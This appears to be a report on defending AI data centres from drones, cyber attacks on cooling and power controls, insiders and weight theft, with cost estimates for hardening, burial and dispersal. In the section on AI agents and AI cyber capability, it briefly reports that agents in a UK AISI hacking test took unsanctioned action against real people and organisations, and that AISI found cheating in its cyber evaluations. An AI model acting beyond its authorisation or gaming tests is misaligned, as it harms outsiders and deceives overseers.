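Accidents give a better idea of how much damage a loss of cooling can do. In October 2023 a cooling fault at a data centre in Singapore disrupted two banks until the next day. About 2.5 million payments and cash-machine transactions failed, according to Dragos' *Data Centre Operations*. Operators may have less time to react at AI data centres, because the racks produce so much heat. SecuriThings reports that an analyst at the Uptime Institute worries that this time is shrinking, although the institute's data show outage rates falling for five years in a row.

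Chips normally slow down or shut off when they get too hot, so if this protection works, a cooling failure is more likely to stop an AI data centre than to destroy its hardware.

### What attackers have done to real controls

On 29 December 2025, an attack hit the control systems of a Polish power station that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. It shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment. The operators reacted quickly, and no customer lost heat or electricity, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. A British power facility had a four-day outage after a cyber attack, according to TrendAI's *UK power facility cyberattack shutdown*.

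In August 2026, ransomware (software that locks a victim's systems until the victim pays) disrupted the ventilation, doors and lifts of a Canadian hospital. Staff switched to manual workarounds. The health authority said clinical services were not interrupted, according to Paubox's *Ransomware hit hospital doors and ventilation not records* (2026), which cites CBC News.

The attacks most relevant to cooling came that autumn. On 11 October news broke that intruders had changed the settings of supermarket refrigerators in France and other European countries, some to as high as 50 °C, and shops had to destroy food. Around the start of November a similar attack reportedly affected supermarkets in at least nine countries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks* (2026).

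Intruders then reached the cold rooms of France's national blood service through one of its suppliers. Infosecurity Magazine reports that they turned the rooms to 110 °C. This was presumably the setting rather than the temperature the rooms reached, because KJZZ's *Health intel-sharing group warns industry in wake of cyberattack* (2026) reports that the service noticed in time to save the blood.

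The United States may have had similar attacks. Its defence department was treating freezer failures at shops on military bases in August as suspected hacking, but Reuters could not establish whether investigators had found the cause, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Cyber Threats to Refrigeration Systems*.

In Poland and at the hospital, people who could run things by hand limited the harm. Early detection saved the blood service. An AI data centre can likewise train staff to run the cooling manually and fit temperature alarms that don't depend on the main control system. MeriTalk notes that an intruder may also hide the true temperature from the operator, so an independent alarm is more useful than a second screen showing the control system's data.

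Cyber attacks can destroy equipment too. Stuxnet, malicious software that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, is thought to have wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant around 2010. But states with exceptional resources worked on it for years and tailored it to one kind of plant, so it is weak evidence that ordinary criminals could do the same to a data centre.

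### A microgrid attack, in simulation only

Yu, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *AIDC Microgrid Vulnerability Assessment Under Computing-Power Coordinated Attacks*, simulated an attack on an AI data centre and its microgrid, a small local power network with a solar farm, batteries and a connection to the main grid. The attack interfered with both the data centre's demand for power and the solar farm's controls.

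Within the limits set in the study, neither kind of attack made the system unstable by itself. Together, at certain moments, they pushed the frequency of the solar equipment more than 20 per cent from its normal value. The model covered five days, or 7,200 minutes. In about two thirds of those minutes, the combined attack could work under at least one of the conditions treated as plausible in the model. It could work under at least 90 per cent of those conditions (weighted by likelihood) in only 41 minutes.

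Yu and colleagues assume that the attacker already has access to the solar farm's controls, though gaining that access may be the hardest part of the attack. They simulated a data centre drawing about 20 kilowatts, less than a fifth of what one Nvidia rack uses, based on electrical measurements from a university data centre. They did not test the attack on hardware. In a real microgrid, protective equipment would probably disconnect long before the frequency moved that far, so the site would lose power but its chips might not be damaged.

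The result does not show that a large AI campus faces this danger today. But Song and colleagues note that power equipment and large loads have already caused oscillations in real facilities without any attacker, so the physics is not in doubt. The result also supports planning for computing and power supply together, because a team watching only one of them would see a disturbance that looked harmless.

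### A hacker, an insider and a drone

The cost of a remote attack varies enormously. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) mentions earlier work in which estimates differed by six orders of magnitude. If the cheapest operation cost $1,000, the most expensive would cost $1 billion. An average would be useless for planning, so an owner has to decide which attackers to defend against.

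| | Remote attack | Insider | Drone strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to prepare | From almost nothing to the budget of a large state operation | Often little money, but needs a person with access | About $35,000 per drone, plus launch crews and intelligence |
| Reuse against other sites | High until owners fix the flaw | Low; usually limited to one company | Each strike uses up more drones |
| Chance of being traced | Often low, and tracing takes time | High, because few people have access | High for a state at war |
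| How lasting the damage is | Usually hours or days; longer if equipment breaks | From hours to permanent loss of data | Often months; data without a copy may be lost |
| Evidence | Real attacks on power and building controls | Real cases at technology companies | Real strikes on data centres in 2026 |

A drone usually does more damage than a cyber attack. A fire that destroyed a tenth of the servers and networking at a 1-gigawatt site would cost as much as leaving all of them idle for six months. But if the same software flaw stopped ten such sites for four days (a common-cause failure), the waste would be $560 million, at $14 million a day for each site.

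Remote attackers can also hide their identity more easily. No one had publicly identified the culprits behind the refrigeration attacks when Infosecurity Magazine and KJZZ reported on them in early November. A government that wants to avoid reprisals may value this anonymity more than the money it saves by attacking remotely.

Lohn points out that insiders need less technical skill because they already have access. Some do damage by mistake, but a former Cisco engineer showed how little money deliberate sabotage can take. In 2018, about five months after resigning, he got into the company's cloud systems and deleted 456 virtual machines. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, more than 16,000 accounts on Cisco's video-conferencing service stopped working for up to two weeks. The company spent about $1.4 million on staff time and refunded customers more than $1 million. A court sentenced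 him to two years in prison.

Cancelling his access when he left would have cost almost nothing. Current employees are harder to guard against because they need access to do their jobs. A company can require two people to approve dangerous changes, which makes sabotage by one person much harder but also slows routine work.

Suppliers' staff can be insiders too. LineaEDP reports that outside companies have permanent remote access to many data-centre systems, and the blood service's attackers got in through a supplier. BRG's *When Cyber Meets Concrete*, which presents a scenario in which an outage starts with a building management system, recommends that operators assume someone will target their suppliers. It also suggests comparing records from doors, temperature sensors and networks, so that a login from an engineer who has not entered the building might raise an alarm.

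AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, may need similar limits. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its own tests of hacking ability had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Because the agents were being tested on hacking, this doesn't show that an agent managing a cooling system would misbehave, but an operator would still be wise to give it only the access its job requires.

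### Does AI make skilled intrusion cheaper?

AISI measures the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The length would grow almost sixfold in a year at the newer rate, compared with nearly threefold at the older one. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends.

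One of AISI's longer tests simulates an attack on a network with industrial controls, the kind of technology that runs power plants. In April 2026 a version of Mythos Preview failed this test. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network and never reached the controls, according to The Decoder. By May, a newer version of the same model had completed the test in 3 of 10 attempts.

The simulated networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. AISI has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, so its estimates for the best models are uncertain. It has since found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, which makes individual scores harder to interpret.

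These tests measure skill, so the effect on cost has to be inferred. In the capped tests, a model could process up to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per task, which would cost about $63 at an assumed price of $25 per million. Eight hours of an expert's time, at an assumed $100 an hour, would cost $800, nearly thirteen times as much. But the model replaces only part of an attacker's work, since someone still has to gain access, stay hidden and understand the equipment. For a criminal group without experts, the change may be larger than this ratio implies, because the group can now attempt things it could not do before.

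Restricting access to the best models gives defenders some time. In July 2026 AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. If the current gap holds, the abilities that AISI reported in May will be freely available by about the end of 2026.

Google has disrupted the first known campaign to use an AI-developed attack on a previously unknown flaw, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*. The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) said in June that they expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence within months. They also warned that AI shortens the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it,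 according to iTnews' *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks*.

### Defenders have the same tools

Owners can use the same AI models as attackers to find flaws before attackers do. AISI staff spent two weeks using frontier models to search a test copy of their research platform for flaws, and found and fixed several real problems. Expert Insights quotes a British official who said the government was finding flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* adds that AI can help detect and respond to intrusions.

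A software fix also has a cost advantage over a wall, though the two protect against different threats. The fix is developed once and then installed at each site, while a wall has to be built again every time. If a fix costs $1 million to develop and $20,000 to install at each site, protecting 50 sites costs $2 million. If strengthening the buildings of a 1-gigawatt site added 5 per cent to its construction cost, it would cost about $600 million, or $30 billion for 50 such sites.

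Disconnecting a controller from the internet is a cheap fix, and it spread quickly after the refrigeration attacks. By 5 November, less than four weeks after the first reports, the number of affected controllers that outsiders could reach online had fallen by 53 per cent, according to Infosecurity Magazine. But nearly half were still exposed, and the second wave of attacks had hit a different manufacturer's equipment, so owners who had secured only the first product were still vulnerable.

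Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do, and concluded that AI will strengthen some and weaken others. For building controls, AI will probably help attackers more than defenders at first. A cloud company can update its servers within days, but a cooling controller may stay in service for many years, and its operator may be reluctant to restart it while the chips are running. Claroty found that 40 per cent of building management systems run outdated software, which suggests that available fixes often don't reach them.

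An owner can reduce this disadvantage without waiting for better software. Separating building controls from the office network and the internet limits what intruders can reach, whichever flaw they have found. The American agencies' advice, reported by MeriTalk, includes this separation, strong passwords and offline backups. None of these measures is new or very expensive.

### Sabotage and theft need different defences

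A saboteur wants to shut the site down, whereas a thief usually wants it to keep running. The most valuable thing to steal is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A measure that protects a site against sabotage may not protect the weights from theft, and can make theft easier.

| Measure | Against sabotage | Against theft of weights |
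|---|---|---|
| Walls and interceptors against drones | Helps | No effect |
| Generators and spare cooling | Helps | No effect |
| Copies of the model at other sites | Helps | Adds places to steal it from |
| Encryption of stored weights | Little effect | Helps if the keys are safe |
| A strict limit on outgoing data | Little effect | Helps |
| Separate networks for building controls | Helps | Small effect |
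| Vetting, and two people for sensitive actions | Helps | Helps |

Limits on outgoing data slow down theft because models are large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A thief could copy it in under half an hour over a 10-gigabit connection, but would need more than 18 days at 10 megabits per second, which gives the owner much more time to notice. However, the owner needs the same fast connection to send checkpoints to another site in case of an attack. A team responsible only for preventing theft or only for backups is therefore likely to choose the wrong limit.

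In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND studied how to prevent the theft of AI models. The most capable attacker it considered was a state that puts up to 1,000 skilled people and $1 billion into a single operation over several years. These figures define a category of attacker and don't come from a real operation. RAND judged that companies could not yet protect their models against such an attacker without help from governments.

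The report recommends measures but doesn't estimate the cost of protecting a whole site, so only a rough estimate is possible. If a 1-gigawatt site hired 200 extra security staff at $200,000 a year each and bought $200 million of special equipment that lasted five years, the total would average $80 million a year, or about 0.2 per cent of the site's $38 billion cost. The staffing and equipment figures are guesses, and spending several times as much might still not keep out a determined state.

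Idle servers could cost as much as the guards and security equipment. The servers and networking lose about $5.2 billion in value a year, so stricter access rules that left them idle for 1 per cent more of the time would waste $52 million a year. This may be why companies hesitate to adopt the strictest rules even when they can easily afford the security equipment.

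## What does hardening a building achieve, and where does it stop?

Hardening means changing a site so that an attack does less damage. Fences and vehicle barriers can cost a few million dollars. By Russian estimates, protective structures add 5 to 10 per cent to the cost of building a data centre above ground, while building it underground adds 30 to 40 per cent. These measures protect the chips better than they protect the service, because a data centre needs power, fibre and cooling from outside to keep running.

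### Distance, fences and nets

Distance costs least before the owner has chosen a site, because a finished data centre can't be moved. Blast weakens quickly as it spreads, so keeping vehicles well away from a wall can help as much as thickening it. Distance from a border or an obvious military target helps too. Russia's digital ministry approved recommendations on protecting data centres in October 2026, including that planners consider how far a site is from borders, airfields, energy facilities and transport hubs, according to iXBT's *Стратегические российские дата-центры предложили прятать под землёй* (2026). But a drone with a range of 2,000 km leaves few safe places in a country at war.

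Forbes' *AI Data Centers Are Now A Big Geopolitical Risk* reports a security contractor's figure of $5 million to $20 million for fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers, even at smaller sites. If that describes a 100-megawatt site, the cost is $50,000 to $200,000 per megawatt. Larger sites cost less per megawatt to enclose, because a square with ten times the area has only about three times the perimeter. At 1 gigawatt, the total would be roughly $16 million to $63 million, or at most about half a per cent of Epoch AI's $12 billion figure for land, buildings and utility works.

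These barriers work against intruders and car bombs, which have worried owners longer than drones have. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) lists blast-proof windows and doors that resist forced entry among the usual precautions. An owner can add most of these to a finished site, but none stops a drone or a hacker.

Screens and nets are meant to protect against drones. The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* reports that the Russian ministry recommends making existing data centres harder to see from the air, and that operators have begun to install anti-drone nets. Hiding a large site is probably not worth much effort, since anyone can find it in old satellite images. Nets are more useful because they may stop a small drone or make it explode farther from the equipment, but they are less reliable against a long-range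 drone with a heavy warhead. *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russian oil company Rosneft admitted in a leaked document that many such defences could not guarantee protection from explosions or debris.

### Shelters and concrete

Part of a data centre's power and cooling equipment stands outdoors, where fragments can damage it even if a drone misses the building. The head of the hosting company RUVDS said in an interview, cited by Antoniuk, that some Russian operators had begun to strengthen the protection around this equipment before the October strikes. Autonomy Global's *Drone Threat to Data Centers*, from the trade press, recommends barriers and enclosures as a first investment, partly because most need no regulator's approval. Jamming or shooting down a drone, by contrast, is illegal for private companies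 in many countries.

The best cost estimates come from iKS-Consulting, a Russian consultancy cited by the business magazine Inc. Russia. It estimates that an ordinary above-ground data centre costs 1.2 to 1.3 billion roubles (about $15 million) per megawatt and that protective structures would add 5 to 10 per cent, or about $0.7 million to $1.6 million per megawatt. Epoch AI estimates a lower construction cost, of which 5 to 10 per cent would be $600 million to $1.2 billion for a 1-gigawatt site, or 2 to 3 per cent of the $38 billion total. A consultant quoted by Forbes gives a similar figure for advanced security in general, up to 5 per cent of construction costs.

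Russian providers expect their prices to rise by about 10 per cent, according to Kommersant. An AI company that owns its chips should see a much smaller increase, because the building is only about a third of its cost. A provider that mainly rents out space and power owns few chips, so the building makes up far more of what it charges for.

Reinforced concrete can stop fragments and the blast from a near miss, and a strong enough structure can withstand a direct hit by a drone. Concrete designed to withstand drones gives much less protection against large missiles. In July 2026 the Russian insurer VSK invited offers for space for 50 racks in a data centre that could survive a drone attack and meet Tier III, a common reliability standard, CNews reported. The invitation doesn't show that anyone could supply such a building, or what it would cost.

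Walls are easier to add to a finished site than a protective roof. A separate wall stands on its own foundations, but a concrete slab half a metre thick weighs about 1.2 tonnes per square metre, several times what an ordinary flat roof can carry, so the builder has to put up a second structure over the building to hold it. That may be why Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that adding protection to large existing sites would take significant time and effort.

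### Spare power and cooling

Spare power and cooling equipment lets a site keep working after it loses some. This equipment costs roughly $6 million to $10.5 million per megawatt, if the Russian estimate for a site like Yandex's in Vladimir holds elsewhere. Duplicating all of it at a 1-gigawatt site would cost $6 billion to $10.5 billion, and few owners would do that only because of drones. An owner could instead divide the equipment into separate units that each serve a tenth of the chips, and build twelve. The two spares would cost $1.2 billion to $2.1 billion, and the site could lose any two units without stopping a chip.

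This works only if the units can take over from each other and stand far enough apart that one fire can't reach several of them. It also fails if one software flaw stops all twelve. But spares help after storms, breakdowns and mistakes as well as attacks, while a concrete wall may never be needed. An owner can add spares to a finished site that has room, although large transformers may take years to arrive.

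### Underground

Burial protects chips from drones and many missiles. Russia's digital development ministry now recommends it for strategic data centres, those whose loss could disrupt key state functions for an hour or more. It would accept solid above-ground buildings for sites of regional or economic importance, and ordinary buildings for corporate data centres. The minister, Maksut Shadaev, said in November that he preferred moving data centres underground to moving them abroad, according to the Russian magazine Expert. The state-controlled telecoms company Rostelecom is discussing a buried site with the mining company Nornickel. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) reports that planners in the UAE are considering building some of the 5-gigawatt campus underground.

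A buried data centre needs rock support, waterproofing, mine ventilation, gas monitoring, special fire systems, escape routes and lifts for heavy equipment. iKS-Consulting estimates that a buried data centre costs 30 to 40 per cent more than one above ground with the same capacity and reliability. Based on Epoch AI's figures, this would add $3.6 billion to $4.8 billion to the cost of a 1-gigawatt site, or around a tenth of its total cost.

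Larry Hall, who owns an American company that sells space in bunkers, gave Jones a higher estimate of more than $2,000 per square foot for a new hardened bunker, twice the cost of a building above ground. His figure covers only the structure, not power, cooling or servers. If a 1-gigawatt site needs 4 million square feet, the structure would cost $8 billion underground and $4 billion above ground. Burial would therefore add $4 billion, about the same as the Russian estimate. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the floor area is an assumption and Hall's clients mostly want much smaller sites.

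Reusing an old mine or bunker can be cheaper. TechTarget's *Benefits and challenges of underground data centers* even claims that it costs significantly less than a new building above ground. One of Hall's prices, $45 million for an existing bunker of 54,000 square feet (about $830 per square foot), fits this claim. But a 1-gigawatt site might need more than seventy bunkers of that size.

| Measure | Extra cost at 1 gigawatt | Helps against | Doesn't help against | Can an owner add it later? |
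|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fences and vehicle barriers | Roughly $16–63 million | Intruders, car bombs | Drones, missiles, hackers | Yes, if there is room |
| Nets, shelters, concrete | $0.6–1.2 billion | Small drones, fragments, near misses; sometimes a direct hit by a drone | Large missiles, hackers | Mostly; a heavy roof is difficult |
| One fifth more power and cooling equipment | $1.2–2.1 billion | Partial damage from any cause | Loss of chips, flaws shared by every unit | Yes, with room and long waits |
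| Burial | $3.6–4.8 billion, plus delay | Drones, many missiles | Hackers, insiders, loss of power or cooling | No |

Existing underground data centres are small. *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) describes them as an expensive niche, mostly in old caves, mines and military shelters. Pionen, about 30 metres below Stockholm, occupies a 1943 civil defence bunker with a floor area of about 1,100 square metres. The Norwegian company Green Mountain has a roughly 26-megawatt site in a former NATO ammunition store. Lefdal, in a former Norwegian mine, advertises room for about 200 megawatts, which would be a fifth of New Carlisle's capacity.

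Russia is unlikely to change this soon. An independent expert quoted by Inc. Russia expects five to ten buried data centres there by 2031, of 5 to 10 megawatts each. They would total at most 100 megawatts, less than a tenth of New Carlisle. Another executive points out that the builder must find stable ground with power and fibre nearby.

The governor of Kemerovo, a coal-mining region in Siberia, has suggested using worked-out open pits instead. He says a pit 300 metres deep could hold a building of 10 to 16 storeys. This would solve the problem of space. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes* also mentions the pits' natural protection from bombing. But an open pit has no roof, so the building would still need its own.

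### Where a gigawatt of heat goes

A site that draws 1 gigawatt has to get rid of almost 1 gigawatt of heat continuously, above ground or below it.

Rock can't absorb that much heat. If the walls of a cavern are 20 °C warmer than the rock ten metres behind them, ordinary rock conducts about 6 watts through each square metre of wall. At that rate, 1 gigawatt would need about 170 square kilometres of wall. The cool surroundings that TechTarget counts as an advantage help a small server room but make almost no difference to a large AI data centre.

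Removing 1 gigawatt of heat with air alone would be hardest, because air that warms by 15 °C would have to flow at about 55,000 cubic metres a second. Water carries heat far better than air. If the water warms by 10 °C, the flow needed is about 24 cubic metres a second, more than a third of the average flow of the Thames where it reaches London. Evaporation needs much less water, around 0.4 cubic metres a second or 35,000 cubic metres a day, but the vapour has to escape into the open air.

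A 10-megawatt site needs only a hundredth of these amounts, which is one reason bunkers suit small data centres. The two Norwegian sites also have cold water from a fjord. Inc. Russia reports that going underground can reduce cooling costs, and the governor of Kemerovo hopes to use water from mines and underground rivers. The savings may well be real at the sizes Russia is planning, but few mines have enough cold water for a gigawatt site.

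A buried 1-gigawatt site therefore needs large pipes or shafts to the surface and somewhere to release the heat. It can store cold water underground for emergencies, but each hour at full power would use about 86,000 cubic metres, or 34 Olympic swimming pools. The stored water is enough for an orderly shutdown or to keep a few important services running, but not for weeks of normal work.

Burial can thus mean that an attack interrupts a site instead of destroying it, which is valuable when the servers and networking cost $26 billion. But if a 1-gigawatt site had to wait two to six months for new power and cooling equipment, as Yandex might, its idle servers and networking would still lose about $0.9 billion to $2.6 billion in value. An owner who buries the chips should therefore also spread out the surface equipment and keep spares.

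### Would burial cost hundreds of billions?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are much more pessimistic about burial. They argue that a state that wants a monopoly on the most advanced AI and fears attack by rivals might put its data centre deep underground, because no one can currently defend one above ground from hypersonic missiles. Construction could then take three to five times as long as usual, and total spending would rise into "the several hundreds of billions" of dollars.

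They give no calculation or source for this figure and don't say how large the data centre would be. The figure is also the cost of the whole project, including chips, rather than the extra cost of burial.

The claim is very hard to believe for a 1-gigawatt site. If the total were $300 billion, with $26 billion of that for servers and networking, construction would cost $274 billion, about 23 times Epoch AI's figure. The claim makes more sense for a 10-gigawatt project, the size Ostrovsky mentions for the end of the decade. At today's prices, such a site would cost $380 billion even if it were built above ground.

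Burying those 10 gigawatts would add $36 billion to $48 billion at the Russian rate. A shelter against advanced missiles would surely cost more than one against drones. If burial tripled the cost of construction, it would add $240 billion and bring the total to $620 billion. The claim that burial itself costs hundreds of billions is therefore true only if the site is huge and the premium is several times higher than the Russian estimate. Both are possible, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't make the case for either.

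Protecting a building against a Shahed's 40-kilogram warhead is much easier than protecting one against a hypersonic missile. The argument is therefore not evidence that hardening buildings in the Gulf against cheap drones is unaffordable.

Their other objections to burial are stronger. They point out that insiders and hackers can still reach a buried site, that saboteurs have years to interfere during construction, and that a rival can threaten something else the state values. They also warn that cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground is much harder than cooling a small one, and heat calculations support them. Expansion is also difficult, because if the owner later needs ten times as many chips, digging a bigger cavern around a working data centre is impractical.

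### The cost of waiting

Hall expects an underground data centre to take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. Hendrycks and colleagues' multiple would mean four and a half to nine years if an ordinary site takes 18 to 21 months, and up to 15 years if it takes three years. The estimates may differ because Hall builds shelters for private clients, while Hendrycks and colleagues have a giant supercomputer in mind.

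Delay is most expensive when the chips have already arrived. If burying a 1-gigawatt site delays it by 18 months while its servers and networking equipment sit in a warehouse, the equipment loses $7.8 billion in value, at $5.2 billion a year. That is more than the burial itself costs, which is $3.6 billion to $4.8 billion.

A sensible owner would order the chips later and get newer ones for the same money. The $12 billion tied up in the unfinished building would still cost about $1 billion a year at 8 per cent interest, and the owner would lose the site's income. For a company trying to train the leading model, falling behind may matter more than either of these losses. At the current pace, the computing capacity of the largest data centre would grow about sixfold in those 18 months.

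Burying a data centre does not always delay its opening. Where a grid connection takes five to ten years, as Song and colleagues report, the builder may be able to dig while waiting for power. Whether to bury the building then depends on money and geology rather than time.

The same arithmetic applies to smaller measures. Russian companies expect additional infrastructure to take 6 to 12 months, according to iXBT's *Российские ЦОДы защитят от атак дронов* (2026). If a $1.2 billion shelter delayed a site full of chips by three months, the delay would cost as much as the shelter. Owners should therefore design protection into new buildings and, at finished sites, build it around the equipment while the equipment keeps running.

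### A smaller fire, a shorter repair

Roman Chustuzian of the Russian investment firm Kama Flow argues that shelters, nets, sensors and duplicate connections are worth buying even if they add 5 to 10 per cent to the cost of a site. The alternative, he says in TechRadar's *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed*, is months of downtime and the loss of 87 per cent of the site's value. He is probably right for a site that Ukraine is likely to attack. But he assumes that the site will be attacked and that the protection will prevent the whole loss. A site in Sweden may never be attacked, and a net may save only part of the building if one drone gets through.

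Hardening can be worth the expense even if it saves only part of the building. KPMG's *Data centres on the frontline building resilience in a war environment* (2026) recommends combining stronger structures with compartmentation, which means dividing a site so that fire, smoke and water can't spread. Suppose a 1-gigawatt site has 20 halls with $1.3 billion of servers and networking in each. If a drone starts a fire that spreads through four halls, the owner loses $5.2 billion of equipment. Fire walls wouldn't stop the drone, but if they kept the fire to one hall, they would reduce the loss by $3.9 billion, to $1.3 billion.

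Compartments would also limit the kind of water damage that firefighting caused at AWS's sites. Separate modules may have saved part of Yandex's capacity in Kaluga. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of hardened and ordinary data centres hit by the same weapon, so estimates of how much damage a wall prevents depend mainly on engineering judgement.

Hardening can also shorten repairs. Based on the repair times estimated for Yandex, a hall whose structure stays standing could return to service about a year earlier than one that has to be rebuilt, if replacement chips are available. At a 1-gigawatt site with 20 halls, a year's use of one hall's equipment is worth about $260 million, far less than the value of the equipment that fire walls might save.

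## Does spreading compute over many sites help?

An owner can spread computing over several sites (dispersal) instead of hardening one, so that a single attack cannot disable all of it. The owner then has less to lose at each site. Dispersal works well against a fire or a single drone, but less well against a military campaign, because an enemy that can reach one site in a country can usually reach the others.

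### Why two zones failed at once

Cloud companies already spread their computing by dividing each region into availability zones. According to AWS's *Availability Zones*, the zones in a region have separate power and networks and share no generators or cooling equipment. AWS also updates its software in one zone at a time, so that a faulty update can't stop them all. The page's list of events that should never hit two zones together includes power and water failures, cut fibre, earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods, but not armed attack.

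Zones have to be fairly close together, because many services save each change in more than one zone before they confirm it to the customer. In Data Center Dynamics' *AWS infrastructure SVP criticizes how Azure and Google Cloud define availability regions*, the AWS executive Peter DeSantis gives a target of about one millisecond for a signal's round trip between zones. Light in a fibre covers about 200 km in that time, so the zones can be at most 100 km apart. DeSantis argues that beyond "a handful of miles" more distance adds little safety, which is true for tornadoes, but more distance does help against attack by an air force.

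AWS's storage service S3 keeps data in at least three zones and is designed to survive the loss of one. In the UAE, it ran normally after the first zone lost power, and many requests began to fail only when a second zone also had problems, according to webhosting.today's *Fire and power cuts at an AWS data centre in the UAE* (2026). S3 worked as designed, but Iran's attack affected more zones than it was built to lose. AWS later said much the same about Bahrain, where the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", according to Reuters' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

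The third UAE zone kept running in March, but by September AWS described all three as affected, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*.

### Common-cause failure in numbers

Suppose each of three zones has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, independently of the others. The chance that exactly two fail is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99, and the chance that all three fail is 0.01³. The chance that at least two fail in the same year is therefore about 3 in 10,000.

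A 1 per cent chance of a military campaign that disables several zones would raise the chance of losing two or more to about 1.03 per cent, more than thirty times what it was without that threat. Nearly all of the risk would then come from the campaign, so halving every zone's own failure rate would reduce the total only to about 1.01 per cent.

Extra zones in the same area don't help much either if the campaign can reach them. A copy in another region helps only if that region is outside the war. AWS treats the UAE and Bahrain as separate regions, yet Iran damaged sites in both on the same morning. A customer whose only two copies were in Bahrain and the UAE zone that AWS has written off lost both, unless it moved one before Bahrain went offline in April. A copy in Europe would have survived. If the Gulf and the European region each had an independent 1 per cent chance of disaster in a given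 year, the chance of losing both that year would be about 1 in 10,000.

A fault in shared software can also disable several sites at once. In October 2025, a long AWS outage began in the United States without any damage to the buildings. theCUBE Research blames shared control software and a shared system for looking up internet addresses, which separate zones did not protect. A company that spreads its computing over ten sites but manages them all through one login system has a similar weakness.

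### The UAE rethinks its campus

The war has already changed plans for the largest AI project in the Gulf, according to six people who spoke to Reuters in September 2026. The UAE had planned its 5-gigawatt campus as a single 26-square-kilometre site, but four of the six said it would now probably become a network of data centres spread across the country. The first phase, Stargate UAE, would go ahead at its current site, with some changes to protect it from air attack.

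Officials are also considering putting some buildings underground, and the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The redesign includes interceptors and jammers, and probably blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling. Reuters could not establish how close the UAE was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the cost and timetable.

G42, which leads the project, told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and the details were under continuous review. In late October The National's *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence* (2026) still described a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The two accounts are compatible if only the later phases are in doubt. Demand for those phases is also less certain. Tom's Hardware, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI, which was expected to take a fifth of the capacity,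 had not signed a lease more than a year after the announcement.

Spreading compute over several sites makes losses smaller but more frequent, and doesn't by itself lower the average loss. Suppose each site has a 2 per cent chance of a successful attack in a year, and that such an attack stops the whole site. A single 5-gigawatt campus then loses 0.1 gigawatts a year on average (2 per cent of 5), and so do five 1-gigawatt sites combined. If the attacks are independent, splitting the campus into five sites cuts the chance of losing everything from 2 per cent to about 3 in a billion, but raises the chance of losing at least one site to nearly 10 per cent.

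In a war, attacks on separate sites wouldn't be independent. Drones hit three of Yandex's five large sites within four nights, and Iran's Shahed drones can reach all of the UAE. The Emirati plan to use five sites would still force Iran to find, attack and check the damage to five targets instead of one.

Spreading compute over many sites also spreads out its defences. Suppose, as before, that one crew has time to engage 15 drones and stops 90 per cent of those, and that the UAE has five crews. If 20 drones attack a single campus guarded by all five crews, and each crew's weapons reach across the campus, the crews can engage all 20 and an average of two get through. If each crew guards its own site and all 20 drones attack the same one, that site's crew can engage only 15 and an average of 6.5 get through.

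A big campus with a strong defence may therefore be the better choice against cheap drones. A square campus of 26 square kilometres is about 5 km across, and a 40-kilogram warhead can damage only a tiny part of it. The case for a network is stronger against threats that could stop the entire campus at once, such as the loss of its power supply, a flaw in its control software or a barrage of large missiles.

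### What extra sites cost

More sites need more fence and more guards. A square campus of 26 square kilometres has a perimeter of about 20 km, while five squares with the same total area have about 46 km. Five air-defence crews would cost $25 million a year, using the earlier assumption of $5 million in annual wages per crew. The fence and the crews would both cost little compared with the roughly $190 billion that 5 gigawatts would cost at Epoch AI's rate.

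Skilled staff, permits and grid connections are harder to duplicate across many sites, but smaller sites can be easier to connect to the grid. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* notes that American requests for 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process, and that utilities are reluctant to build lines for a single huge customer that might go bankrupt. It cites an estimate that the existing American grid could supply 76 gigawatts of new data centres if they cut their demand for about 22 hours a year. So for some companies, several medium-sized sites would be the quickest way to get power even if nobody attacked them.

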